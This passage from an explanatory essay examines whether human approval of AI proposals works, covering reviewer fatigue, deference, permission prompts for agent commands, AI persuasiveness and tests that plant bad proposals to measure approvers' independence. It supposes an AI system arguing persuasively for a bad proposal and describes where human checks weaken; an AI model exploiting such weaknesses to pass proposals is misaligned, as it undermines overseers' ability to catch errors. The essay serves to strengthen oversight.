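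Checking an AI system's proposal takes effort too, but the approver can often do it. A patient has no practical way to test a surgeon's prediction, whereas a programmer can read the code an AI system has written. She may not have time, though, and if AI writes code faster than she can read it, each careful review delays other work.

Fear of offending should matter much less with an AI system, because nobody needs to worry that a program will resent a refusal and give them worse care next time. Some of the doctors who worked with GPT-4 did thank it ("Looks great, thanks!"), but people can be polite without being afraid. Pressure from other people could replace that fear. At the company with the 2× target, rejecting AI-written code meant holding up a colleague and working against the boss's goal. No experiment described here has tested whether such pressure makes reviewers more lenient.

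The volume of decisions is new. A man with prostate cancer chooses a treatment once or twice in his life, while Anthropic reports that permission prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The fall in refusals over long sessions suggests that repetition reduces attention, although testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways. Time pressure makes this worse, because the approver knows the agent is idle while it waits for approval.

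AI systems may also be more persuasive than doctors. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. They did not study people approving proposals, but if the skill transfers, an AI system could give a better argument for a bad proposal than any human adviser would have. The apparently supportive citations in the dermatology study show how much that could matter.

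A doctor's deference to an AI can also combine with a patient's deference to the doctor. Suppose that when a doctor is right and the AI is wrong, she adopts the AI's diagnosis 35% of the time, and her patients follow 85% of her recommendations, as the veterans did. The AI's error would then reach treatment in about 30% of those cases, even though both the doctor and the patient had the right to refuse. The patient may never learn that an AI was involved.

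### Is approval still worth having?

Someone who approves routine commands with little scrutiny may still veto one that would delete the company's database, and the rejected plans show that people do refuse proposals that affect something they understand and care about. But a veto may add little to a good automatic check. In Anthropic's experiment, the screening system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

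Approval also creates a record of who agreed to what, and when. After an accident, investigators can use it to find out what the approver saw. But others may mistake the record for proof of scrutiny. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests had human approval but no written comments, and the log doesn't show whether a reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong or didn't read it.

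The best argument for requiring a person's approval is probably accountability. A patient or loan applicant harmed by a bad decision needs someone who must answer for it and has the power to change it. The approver can fill that role even if she missed the error, as long as the organisation gave her enough time and information to have a chance of catching it. Otherwise, a reviewer whose workload has doubled may take the blame for a choice her managers made when they set the target.

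### Measuring independence

An organisation can find out how much judgement its approvers exercise by mixing known good and bad proposals into their ordinary work and comparing the approval rates. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this, since it changed only the text on the screen and ran no dangerous commands.

Bad proposals planted to test an approver should resemble the system's real mistakes, because someone who refuses a command to wipe a disk may still miss a subtle flaw. Approvers who expect frequent tests will also be more alert than usual. The test needs enough bad proposals to give a reliable estimate. If someone rejects 8 out of 10, her true rejection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If she rejects 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. Organisations will usually have to pool results across approvers, and they should include some tests late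 in long sessions.

A test of whether people reject bad proposals should count a proposal as bad if it fails the approver's own aims. For a diagnosis, this usually just means that it is wrong. For a plan or a hiring decision, the approver could first write down what she wants, and the test could then include a competent proposal that ignores it. An approver who catches technical errors but accepts that proposal has left the choice of aims to the AI system.

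Such tests could also show whether a safeguard improves people's judgement or only gives them something else to defer to. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But the ratings came from three other AI models, so the doctors may have examined the doubtful recommendations more closely or may just have followed the ratings. Adding cases in which the ratings were wrong would show which they did.
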